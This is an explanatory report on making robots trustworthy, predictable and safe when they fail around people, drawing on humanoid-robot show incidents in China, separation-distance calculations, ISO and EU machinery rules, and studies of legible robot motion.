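# Designing Robots to Be Trustworthy, Predictable and Safe When They Fail Among People

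## What the three requirements mean and why shared spaces make them hard

Robots that work around people move under computer control in homes, shops, hospital wards, warehouses, streets and other places where people live, work or pass through. Besides getting the task done, their designers owe the people nearby a robot that deserves the reliance placed on it, moves in ways they can anticipate, and hurts nobody when something goes wrong. Many of those people are bystanders, who do not use the robot and have had no training with it.

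On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in the Urumqi Botanical Garden, in Xinjiang, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. A video of the kick spread widely. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes the robot as probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and reports that it was close to children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. The exact cause remains unknown.

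The parents said that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, writes that such shows use pre-programmed moves, that the boy had leaned in close, and that humanoids of this kind are still poor at recognising and avoiding sudden changes around them. Both accounts can be true, since an operator can start a stored kick by remote control. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree G1 User Manual* lists a depth camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by laser, so the hardware could have detected a child within reach. It is unclear whether the show's software used those readings.

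The robot was unsafe because it swung a leg through a space that a child could enter. The performance otherwise went well, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV called the roundhouse kick perfect. Anyone who knew the routine could have predicted the kick, but the boy presumably did not know it. The robot's blue clown wig may also have made a 35-kilogram machine look like a toy to him, though this is a guess. Nothing prompted the robot to fail gracefully, since apparently neither the staff nor the software treated a child within kicking range as a fault.

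Two other accidents at robot shows involved different failures. In November 2025 a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four milk teeth. *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), from 紫牛新闻, reports the account of her mother, who had watched the museum's recordings. She said that the robot, under staff control, took two steps forward and spun with a raised leg while the girl stood still. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its preset path during a show in a shopping mall and knocked over an elderly spectator, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), from the magazine 中国新闻周刊. Better operator training might have prevented the injury in Xiangyang, where, on the museum's account, the robot carried out a command that its operator should not have given.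 In Chengdu, something had to notice that the robot had left its path and stop it before it reached the crowd.

### Trust, predictability and graceful failure

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a robot, whether or not the robot deserves it. Trustworthiness is the property of a robot that makes relying on it appropriate for stated users, tasks and conditions. One can change without the other. Large eyes and a plush covering can raise trust without changing how hard the robot hits, while a capable arm that gives no outward sign of its force limits may get less trust than it merits. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that designers should maximise trustworthiness. Designers should hope for calibrated reliance, which means that people rely on a robot exactly as much as its real capability warrants.

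Pagliarani and colleagues divide trustworthiness into three dimensions. *Safety* means keeping physical risk within bounds that suit the task and the person, before, during and after contact, and recovering safely when normal operation breaks down. Risk combines the severity of a possible injury with its probability. *Behavioural intelligibility* means people can anticipate what the robot will do and infer what it is trying to do. *Perceptual alignment* means people have accurate beliefs about the robot's abilities, limits and role.

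A robot can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A light, padded arm may be nearly incapable of injuring anyone but move too jerkily for people to work beside it, while a heavy arm that sweeps the same arc every ten seconds is easy to anticipate but can break a rib. Poor perceptual alignment can also lead to injury if confused people act in ways the robot's safety bounds don't cover. For example, someone who overestimates a robot may put a hand where the designers assumed no hand would be. Underestimation does less harm, since it mostly leaves useful abilities unused.

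Pagliarani and colleagues propose the framework but say researchers still have to validate its requirements across users, tasks and conditions. The evidence behind it is also uneven. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety. Fewer addressed social and ethical questions, including user trust and how safe people feel.

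Predictability, which falls under behavioural intelligibility, is how well a robot's behaviour matches what an observer who knows its goal would expect. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does *not* know the goal can infer it from the behaviour. If an assistive arm carries a cup towards a patient who cannot tell whether it will hand the cup over or set it down, its motion lacks legibility. If the patient knows that a handover is coming but the arm takes a wide loop past their face, its motion lacks predictability. Both properties have mathematical definitions based on a model of what people expect.

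Neither is the same as reliability, which is how often the robot does what its designers intended. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) conflates reliability with predictability: it calls reliability a core need because people must be able to predict a robot in order to use it. Its arithmetic is about reliability. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. But a perfectly reliable robot can still surprise people. Suppose a delivery robot backs out of the lift on every trip because its best sensors face the rear. It is doing what its engineers intended, but a visitor who expects it to come out forwards steps into its way. An unreliable robot can also be predictable. If a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck under the same sofa every afternoon, the people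 in the house learn to expect it.

Averages can also mislead about predictability. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials, so evaluators have to look for rare events as well as typical ones.

We need three more terms to describe graceful failure. A safe state is a condition in which the robot can remain without causing unacceptable risk. A fallback is the behaviour it switches to when it can no longer carry out its task as intended. Graceful degradation means losing functions step by step rather than all at once, and keeping the safety-relevant ones longest. For example, a robot with a smeared camera might slow down, then stop carrying things while it still detects obstacles, and finally park by the wall.

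Stopping is often a poor fallback. An arm that freezes while holding hot tea over someone's lap has not reached a safe state, and a robot that halts in a doorway during a fire alarm blocks the exit. A bystander also cannot tell whether a motionless robot has stopped out of caution, to yield, to replan or because of a fault, or whether it is about to move again.

### How a robot gets from a request to a movement

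A person on a sofa might ask a robot with a wheeled base, one arm and a camera to fetch a cup of water from the kitchen. The robot would have to find the right cup, carry it through a room where someone else may be walking, and hand it to the person or put it on the table beside them. The person on the sofa is the robot's user, and a visitor crossing the room is a bystander.

Similar machines already work in public. *Exit Stage Left* (2026), from The World of Chinese, describes a robot made by the company Galbot that fetches drinks from refrigerators at a Beijing convenience store but struggles with a bag of potato chips.

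The work starts with sensing. Everything the robot does in response to people depends on data from its cameras, laser scanners and joint angle sensors. These sensors can't detect a toddler behind the sofa, and they often miss a glass door because a laser beam can pass straight through it. At this stage, safety depends on how much the sensors can detect and on knowing what they miss.

Estimation turns the numbers into a description of the room, such as where the cup and the visitor are and which way the visitor is walking. Each of these estimates has some error. If the robot estimates that the visitor is 1.2 metres away and may be wrong by 30 centimetres, a cautious robot has to act as though the distance were 0.9 metres. Software that passes on only the 1.2 figure discards the margin of error, which the robot needs to act safely. The estimate also goes out of date. A person walking at an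 ordinary pace covers more than a metre in a second, so a delay of half a second can use up most of the 0.9 metres. Pagliarani and colleagues list delayed feedback and inaccurate predictions of human motion among the ways collision avoidance fails.

The planner then selects a sequence of actions and a path. Predictability depends mostly on this step, because many paths reach the sofa and the shortest may run close behind the visitor's back. Replanning makes the robot harder to predict. Each time the visitor shifts, the planner may find a slightly better route on the other side of the table, and a robot that keeps switching between the two looks erratic even though each switch improves its route by the planner's measure. A bystander may know that the robot is heading for the sofa and still be unable to say where it will be in two seconds.

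Motor control converts the path into forces at the joints, typically hundreds of times a second. The effect of a collision on a person depends on the robot's speed, its moving mass and the shape of the part that hits them, so both motor control and the design of the body matter. Soft material helps even when every earlier stage has failed, which is why Pagliarani and colleagues treat the body as a safety measure in its own right. But a robot that looks soft can still deliver a harmful blow if it moves fast or has a hard edge under the padding.

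Many newer robots replace the middle of this sequence with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. The Macao Government Information Bureau describes the aim of such systems as learning from vast amounts of data instead of following rigid programming rules. This makes them more flexible, so the same network may handle a mug, a paper cup and a child's beaker. But the network may contain no separate figure for the visitor's distance that an engineer could inspect, and no written rule that explains why the arm went left. Engineers can still cap the speed or add an independent obstacle detector, but those checks operate outside the network and do not explain what happens inside it.

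Perceptual alignment depends on this chain and on many factors outside it. The robot's shape, its voice, its advertising and its first few successful fetches all influence what the user thinks it can do. Someone who has watched it bring water thirty times may hand it a full pot of coffee, assuming it can carry that too.

### Why a fence and a power cut are not enough

Industry solved a version of this problem long ago. A conventional factory arm repeats one job inside a fence. Opening the gate cuts power to the arm's motors, and brakes hold it in place. This works because workers know the rules, the arm's job determines where it moves, and a machine bolted to the floor stays upright without power.

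Much of this would carry over easily to a martial-arts show. Spectators do not need to touch the robot, so keeping them at a distance takes little away from the show, and TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) mentions commentators who want buffer zones at such events. However, nobody has to provide them. The manager of one amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that the trade has no common standard, that common precautions such as a cordon and a safety attendant depend entirely on self-discipline, and that anyone who can afford a robot can go into the business. MYBOTSHOP, the G1's German distributor, warns against letting untrained people operate it, but bystanders never see that warning.

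The cup-fetching robot is a harder case, because its task ends within arm's reach of a person. If it halted whenever anyone came within 1.5 metres, it could never hand over the cup. Pagliarani and colleagues say that robots which rely on avoidance alone may halt or withdraw so often that useful collaboration becomes impossible. The cup-fetching robot's designers have to allow contact and limit its consequences. This requires them to know far more about the people involved than a fence would, because a frail patient in bed cannot step back from a clumsy arm as a nurse can.

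Open-ended tasks also make the three requirements harder to meet. Engineers can list everything a factory arm will touch, but a person at home may want water today and a kitchen knife tomorrow, and may move the furniture in between. A robot's operating envelope is the set of users, places, tasks and conditions for which engineers have specified and tested its behaviour. Both the user and the robot can leave this envelope without noticing in a home, because no physical boundary marks its edge as it does in a factory cell.

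Learned behaviour makes the envelope harder to establish. An inspector can read a rule that a programmer wrote, but can only check a neural network by trying situations and watching, and no set of trials covers every living room. A software update may also change a learned policy while the user still expects the behaviour shown in the first day's instructions. Sárosi found that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

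An emergency stop can make a legged robot fall. On the G1, it puts the joints into a damping mode, in which they resist movement but no longer hold the robot up, and according to MYBOTSHOP the robot slowly falls to the ground. The G1 weighs about 35 kilograms and stands 1.27 metres tall, so it could hurt someone beside it. MYBOTSHOP advises against shutting the robot down while it is standing, and tells anyone who must do so to hold it and lower it by hand. UBTECH, another maker of humanoids, provides a remote command that stiffens the joints and, if that does not take effect in time, an emergency button that cuts the power. The button is on the robot's back, so pressing it requires someone to step within reach of the arms and legs, where UBTECH tells people not to go.

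### How many robots are already out there

Rachman and colleagues put the number of industrial robots at around 5 million. Home robots are more numerous but far simpler. Pagliarani and colleagues report that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have operated in private homes. Because Roombas are low, light and slow, their record is weak evidence about the safety of machines that can lift a kettle. Self-driving taxis, which are heavy and fast, already operate in large cities.

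Humanoids are the fastest-changing category. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, about 33 times as many. In March, Caixin Global (2026) reported a smaller Morgan Stanley forecast of 28,000 deliveries in 2026, twice the 2025 figure. That forecast covers only China and dates from early in the year, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but in both the market at least doubles in a year.

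Practical uses in industry and in the home were still limited as of that March report. Adoption has been faster in entertainment. Robot rental in China was worth roughly 1 billion yuan in 2025, and the research firm iiMedia expects it to pass 10 billion in 2026, according to 中国新闻周刊. The robots appear at museums, shop openings and weddings, where one company hired a small one as a flower girl.

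## Turning the requirements into limits that can be checked

An inspector cannot measure whether a robot deserves trust, so the people who design or buy one have to replace the word "trustworthy" with statements that a test could show to be false, such as "the robot stops within 0.3 seconds." The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets out an order for this work. A manufacturer has to first determine the limits of the machine, then identify its hazards, estimate each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and decide which risks need reducing. After reducing them, the manufacturer repeats the process, since a new safeguard can create a new hazard.

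### Stating the operating envelope

The operating envelope for the cup-fetching robot might set these conditions. The user is an adult who can sit up and grip a cup. Bystanders may be of any age, and nobody has told them anything about the robot. The robot works on one level floor with the lights on and carries one lidded cup weighing up to 400 grams. The user may touch the gripper during a handover, but the robot must avoid touching anyone at all other times.

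Every line creates a requirement that the design must meet. For example, if bystanders can be of any age, the sensors must detect a crawling baby, and if the robot needs the lights on, it must detect when someone switches them off.

The envelope also has to allow for misuse. The Machinery Regulation defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the instructions but "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The user who has received thirty cups of water and then hands the robot a pot of coffee fits this definition, and so does a child who sits on the base for a ride. The Regulation requires the manufacturer to design the hazard out as far as possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn people about any remaining risk. A line in the manual would therefore not be enough in either case, and a gripper too small to hold a coffee pot is better than a label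 forbidding one.

An envelope applies to a particular job as well as a particular machine. In ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. A robot arm that is safe to stand beside when it holds a box of tissues may be unsafe when it holds a hot metal bolt. By the same reasoning, passing every test with cups is very little evidence that a home robot is safe with kitchen knives.

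### From hazards to limits

A hazard list for the cup-fetching robot might start with the arm hitting the user's face, the base running into a visitor, and the base pinning a toddler against a wall. Visitors cross the room several times a day, so a collision is fairly likely, but it would usually cause a bruise. Pinning a toddler is much less likely but could be fatal, so it may deserve more of the designers' effort.

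The severity of harm is easier to estimate than its probability because designers can draw on injury research. Few robots with arms have worked in homes for long, so the probabilities are mostly guesses, and it seems wise to treat an unknown probability as high until trials justify lowering it. The Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to include in their estimates foreseeable hazards that may appear after the sale as the machine's behaviour evolves.

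Each hazard then needs a numerical limit. To protect the user's face, the designers might keep the gripper below shoulder height and cap its speed at 0.25 metres per second within arm's reach of the user. A moving arm's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 0.25 metres per second it has one-sixteenth of the energy it would have at 1 metre per second. To protect the toddler, the designers might cap the base's pushing force and make it back away from anything that resists it.

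These limits depend on whether the designers permit contact. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes the two sets of rules that industry uses. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot may not touch anyone, so it must stay far enough away to stop in time. Under *power and force limiting*, it may touch people but must limit the force and pressure.

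Contact limits have to distinguish a bump, after which a person can recoil, from clamping, which prevents them from moving away. ISO 10218-2 gives limits for both in an informative annex, which only offers guidance. The annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to comply with it. The standard assumes that the people near the robot are working adults, so its contact limits may not be low enough for a frail patient.

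### How far away the robot has to stay

The distance limit has an exact formula. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people who work alongside industrial robots, defined a *protective separation distance*, and ISO moved most of that specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2 in 2025. The idea is that the robot should come to rest before a person walking straight at it can reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula as

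$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. $S_r$ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is how far it travels while braking. $C$ is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

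Suppose the cup-fetching robot is moving at 1.0 metre per second towards a visitor. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, covering 0.15 metres while braking. The last three terms add up to 0.2 metres. The visitor walks at 1.6 metres per second, the value to use when the sensors do not track the person's speed, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). The right-hand column of the table is for a robot that has to sit down to be safe.

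| Term | Robot that stops in 0.3 s | Robot that sits down in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walking, $S_h$ | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 1.5) = 2.56 m |
| Robot's travel before braking, $S_r$ | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel while braking, $S_s$ | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins, $C + Z_d + Z_r$ | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance, $S_p$ | 1.09 m | 3.01 m |

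The visitor's walking makes up more than half of the 1.09 metres. Better sensors could reduce the margins by a few centimetres, but each tenth of a second cut from the stopping time shortens the distance by 16 centimetres. The required distance also depends on the assumed walking speed. If a child ran at the robot at 3 metres per second, it would have to be 1.65 metres.

Designers can also use the formula in reverse to find the fastest speed allowed at a given distance. With the braking assumed here, the cup-fetching robot may move at about 0.78 metres per second when the visitor is 0.9 metres away, and 0.23 at half a metre. The allowed speed reaches zero at 0.36 metres, so its designers have to switch to limiting force for the last half metre before a handover.

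Fast industrial arms can work closer to people. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* describes an arm that moves at up to 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds. It needs only 0.236 metres of separation from a person, before allowing for sensor margins. That figure includes just 5 centimetres for braking, which looks optimistic because an arm that slowed evenly from full speed would travel 25 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. The required separation would then be about 0.44 metres.

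Now suppose a humanoid does the same errand, and its designers consider it safe only once it is sitting on the floor. Sitting down takes 1.5 seconds, and until then it might topple onto someone. The required distance rises to about 3 metres, even if the robot stops moving forward within the first 0.3 seconds. If it instead slowed evenly over the whole 1.5 seconds, the distance would be 3.6 metres. Many living rooms are not much bigger than that, so the robot would have to sit down nearly every time someone came in. The designers therefore have to choose the fallback before they can set the distances, and a slow fallback may make the robot impractical in a room that size.

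Real stopping times vary more than these round numbers show. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, had a Unitree G1 move small cubes inside a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to reach a stable stand after receiving a stop command. A walking robot with one foot in the air generally has to put it down before stopping, so the time depends on when the command arrives, and the distance has to allow for the longest time. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, including the delays in the curtain, the controller and the wireless link. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the cell.

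Even 1.1 seconds may be too low. That figure includes about 0.04 seconds for wireless delay, but if the link fails, the system can wait up to 0.19 seconds before it treats the lost signal as a command to stop. When Ding and colleagues cut the link in twelve trials, the robot never fell over, but it took up to 1.3 seconds to come to a standstill. The extra 0.2 seconds would add about a third of a metre.

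Some engineers try to shorten the distance by identifying what is approaching. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose smaller distances for other machines than for people, because hitting a delivery cart costs money but injures nobody. Their thermal cameras could detect a person up to 4 metres away, though clothing hides some of the body's heat. The shorter distance is safe only if the system never mistakes a person for a cart, and a person pushing a cart would be a difficult case.

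### When the robot has to leave its task

Designers also have to write down in advance which readings end the errand and what the robot does next. "Stop if the situation is unsafe" is useless as a specification, because nobody can test it. For the cup-fetching robot, testable versions might be:

- If no fresh distance reading has arrived for 0.1 seconds, stop the base and hold the cup level.
- If the user has not taken the cup within ten seconds, put it on the table.
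- If the room is too dark for the camera to find a person, finish no further errands and park by the wall.

Each condition has to trigger early enough for the fallback to finish. It also needs someone responsible for deciding when the robot may start again. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm machinery association CEMA, the Machinery Regulation provides for a supervisor of autonomous mobile machines who receives alerts and can stop the machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position. Such machines must also stay safely within a defined working area, using physical borders or obstacle detection.

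The Regulation is stricter about machines whose behaviour evolves. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create danger, even while the machine is learning. A cup-fetching robot could therefore learn a better grip, but it could not reduce its minimum distance from visitors to half a metre because it had made a hundred trips without incident.

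### Which rules apply to which robots

The main rules divide robots by where they work and who may be present, and the differences matter a great deal for a home robot.

| Rules | What they cover | What they leave out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Robots for homes, healthcare and public service | Published February 2025 |
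| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical uses | Final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced | Homes, public places, robots that an operator steers | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery for professionals and consumers | Road vehicles, many household appliances | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

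Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that install a robot for a particular job. The revision took nearly eight years (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the 2011 edition and finds that Part 1 now takes foreseeable misuse into account. Part 1 also has a longer list of exclusions, including consumer products and service robots that interact with the public. The maker of the cup-fetching robot can use the distance formula, but this standard does not require anyone to use it in a home.

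ISO 13482 fits that robot best because it covers service robots and the conditions for physical contact. The 2014 edition remains in place until the revision replaces it. *ISO/FDIS 13482*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), records that the final draft reached the approval stage on 24 July 2025, and ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026. The standard does not cover medical uses, and it is unclear whether bringing water to a hospital patient counts as one.

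Standards cover humanoids even less well. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said at a 2025 trade show that existing standards did not cover humanoids and that no humanoid could yet safely share a space with people (Tech Briefs, 2025). The draft of ISO 25785-1 applies only to industrial workplaces and excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. If the parents in Urumqi were right that staff were controlling the robot that kicked their son, both limits would have excluded it. ISO leaves the integration of such robots into particular jobs to a second part, to be developed separately. Ding and colleagues could assess their light curtain and safety controller by established methods, but they found no standard for the step in which a balancing robot turns a stop command into a stable stand.

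The Machinery Regulation is law, whereas ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive, which applies until January. It covers machinery for consumers but exempts household appliances that EU electrical or radio equipment law already covers. A robot vacuum cleaner is probably exempt, but a mobile robot with an arm is harder to classify. The regulation also exempts equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks, which probably does not include a general-purpose humanoid hired for a show.

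According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess any safety component that relies on self-evolving machine learning. This could include a network that learned to detect people and trigger the stop, but would not include one that only chooses how to hold a cup. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep the stop function separate and simple.

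The European Commission has yet to write the detailed AI requirements for machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements remain fully applicable.

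In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let the driver find out why. Their objection to the wait until 2028 is weak, because the AI Act's rules for other regulated products start on the same day. Their worry about the content of the rules is better founded, because nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will carry the safeguards over.

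In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one as published, on quality management. As for the missing record, the Machinery Regulation requires certain software-based safety systems to keep data on their decisions for a year. But manufacturers keep this data only to prove compliance to a national authority, so this requirement gives the forklift driver no right to see it.

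China has gone furthest towards rules specifically for humanoids. In August its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on testing and safety (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that on 2 December the ministry announced plans for a mandatory standard on ethics and eight others, including electrical and mechanical safety. The ethics standard would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact and to carry a unique code that nobody can alter. The mechanical safety standard seems more likely to prevent a kick like the one in Urumqi, but the ministry is still consulting, until 9 December, on whether to draft it.

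## Making movement predictable and intentions readable

Keeping a safe distance protects people from a robot's movements but doesn't help them coordinate with the robot. A visitor may step left because they wrongly expect the robot to pass on the right, or the user may reach for the same cup as the gripper. Designers can prevent some of these mistakes by choosing a path that meets the distance and speed limits and that people will read correctly.

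*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argued that predictability depends on inferring a robot's path from a known goal, while legibility depends on inferring an unknown goal from the path. It showed that the two can conflict, although roboticists had often assumed that predictable motion would also be legible. A longer version of the work, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), compares the difference to handwriting. People make some effort to write clearly for others, but nobody expects such careful handwriting in a diary.

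### From a cost to a guess about the goal

The mathematical definitions of both properties use a cost function, $C$, which assigns a number to every path. The number rises with whatever the observer thinks an efficient robot would avoid, such as unnecessary length. The most predictable path to a known goal is the one with the lowest $C$. Paths with higher $C$ are still possible but exponentially less likely, with probability proportional to $\exp(-C)$.

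To model the observer's guess about an unknown goal, Dragan and Srinivasa ask what share of all the paths to that goal would begin with the movement seen so far, counting cheap paths more heavily. Adding up every possible path is impractical, so they let the cheapest one stand for the rest. Bayes' rule then gives

$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \dfrac{1}{Z} \cdot \dfrac{\exp(-C[\xi_{S \to Q}] - V_G(Q))}{\exp(-V_G(S))} \cdot P(G)$

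The left side is the probability that the robot is heading for goal $G$, given $\xi_{S \to Q}$, its path from the start $S$ to its current position $Q$. $C[\xi_{S \to Q}]$ is the cost of that path. $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought goal $G$ was before the robot moved, and $Z$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

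The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, leaving only a comparison of how much closer the robot has come to each goal.

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, $G^*$, over the whole movement:

$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \dfrac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$

Here $\xi(t)$ is the robot's position at time $t$, $T$ is the duration, and $f(t)$ is a weight such as $T - t$, which falls to zero at the end. A path therefore scores higher the earlier it makes the goal clear.

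### Two cups on a table

Suppose the gripper starts at (0, 0) and two cups stand at (−0.2, 1.0) and (0.2, 1.0), in metres. The robot is reaching for the right-hand one. The observer thinks both cups are equally likely targets and expects short paths, modelled as a penalty of 10 per metre travelled.

Halfway along the straight path, the gripper is at (0.1, 0.5), which is 0.510 metres from the right-hand cup and 0.583 metres from the left-hand one. Multiplying the difference of 0.073 metres by 10 gives 0.73. The probability that the gripper is heading for the right-hand cup is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−0.73)), or about 0.68, so an observer who guessed that cup would be wrong about one time in three.

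If the gripper instead bows outwards through (0.25, 0.5), the distances become 0.502 and 0.673 metres, and the probability rises to about 0.85, although the path is only about 4% longer. On the straight path, the observer would not be that sure until the gripper had covered three-quarters of the way. If the gripper spends equal time on each half of its path, the curved path raises the legibility score from about 0.62 to 0.70.

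Bowing further brings less and less.

| Halfway point | Probability of the right-hand cup | Extra path length | Probability of the path, relative to the straight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5), straight | 0.68 | 0% | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.5) | 0.85 | 4% | 0.66 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.94 | 27% | 0.07 |
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.97 | 102% | 0.00003 |

The last row describes a gripper that swings a metre out to the side to pick up a cup in front of it. This is the most legible of the four paths by the formula, but a person would probably think that the robot had broken down. The formula leaves out that possibility because it divides all the probability between the two cups. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost of the path while they maximise legibility, and call the permitted paths a *trust region*.

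### What people made of it

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the conflict between predictable and readable movement on 432 people recruited online. They watched slowed-down videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm reaching for one of two objects close together. Each figure had a direct path and an exaggerated one. Some participants were told the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. The others were not told the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

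The direct path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The exaggerated path let people identify the goal sooner and more accurately. It scored 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the direct path, on a measure where random guessing would score 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

People did not find HERB's direct reach more predictable than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought its hand was too big and would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The mathematics assumes that the designer knows the observer's cost function, but people watching an unfamiliar robot may not share one.

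A second experiment varied the cap on exaggeration, using only the moving dot and seven versions of the path, and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose with the cap at first and was highest on average at a cap of 40. It did not fall significantly at higher caps, even at 320, because many people guessed the goal immediately from the exaggerated start of the path. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the path. They were more confident and more often right with the cap of 40 than with either the direct path or the cap of 320. With the cap of 320, they were also much more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

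Some surprise therefore helps, but too much does harm. The value of 40 applies only to this experiment because it depends on the cost function and the layout, so designers would have to find their own value by testing.

These studies used videos and passive viewers. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested legible motion in a task that people and a robot did together, and found that it improved performance, trust and comfort.

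### How well the formulas match people's guesses

Other researchers have proposed different legibility scores, and most tested their own against a single alternative. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten. They designed eight reaching movements by hand, filmed a robot arm performing them towards one of three objects, and stopped each film at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way. They recruited 640 people to guess the target, and checked whether each score ranked the clips in the same order as the share of correct guesses did.

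Most of the correlations were around 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Even that may overstate how well the formulas work, because people guess better as they see more of a movement, so a score that merely rises with progress will correlate with their answers. Several methods that penalise long paths were negatively correlated, apparently for the same reason. The best method by a clear margin uses people's live guesses as part of its score, which makes it accurate but about as much work as asking people every time. Of the methods that take less work, Wallkotter and colleagues recommend one by Bodden and others based on the angle between the gripper's direction of travel and the direction of the goal.

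Each method used its published settings, and tuning might have improved the results. A designer can reasonably use these formulas to propose candidate paths, but the formulas are too weak to replace a trial with people.

One way to make a robot's intentions more readable is to learn observers' expectations from data. In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) trained a neural network to predict which goal an observer would pick after seeing a path. The method can learn directly from people's guesses, but in their experiments they trained it on the output of existing formulas. The network could imitate those formulas in new layouts, but it remains open whether it would predict people's guesses better than the formulas do.

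### What spoils predictability in practice

Pagliarani and colleagues say that jitter, abrupt replanning and unexplained pauses make motion hard to anticipate even when the robot completes its task. The two-cup model handles all three faults badly.

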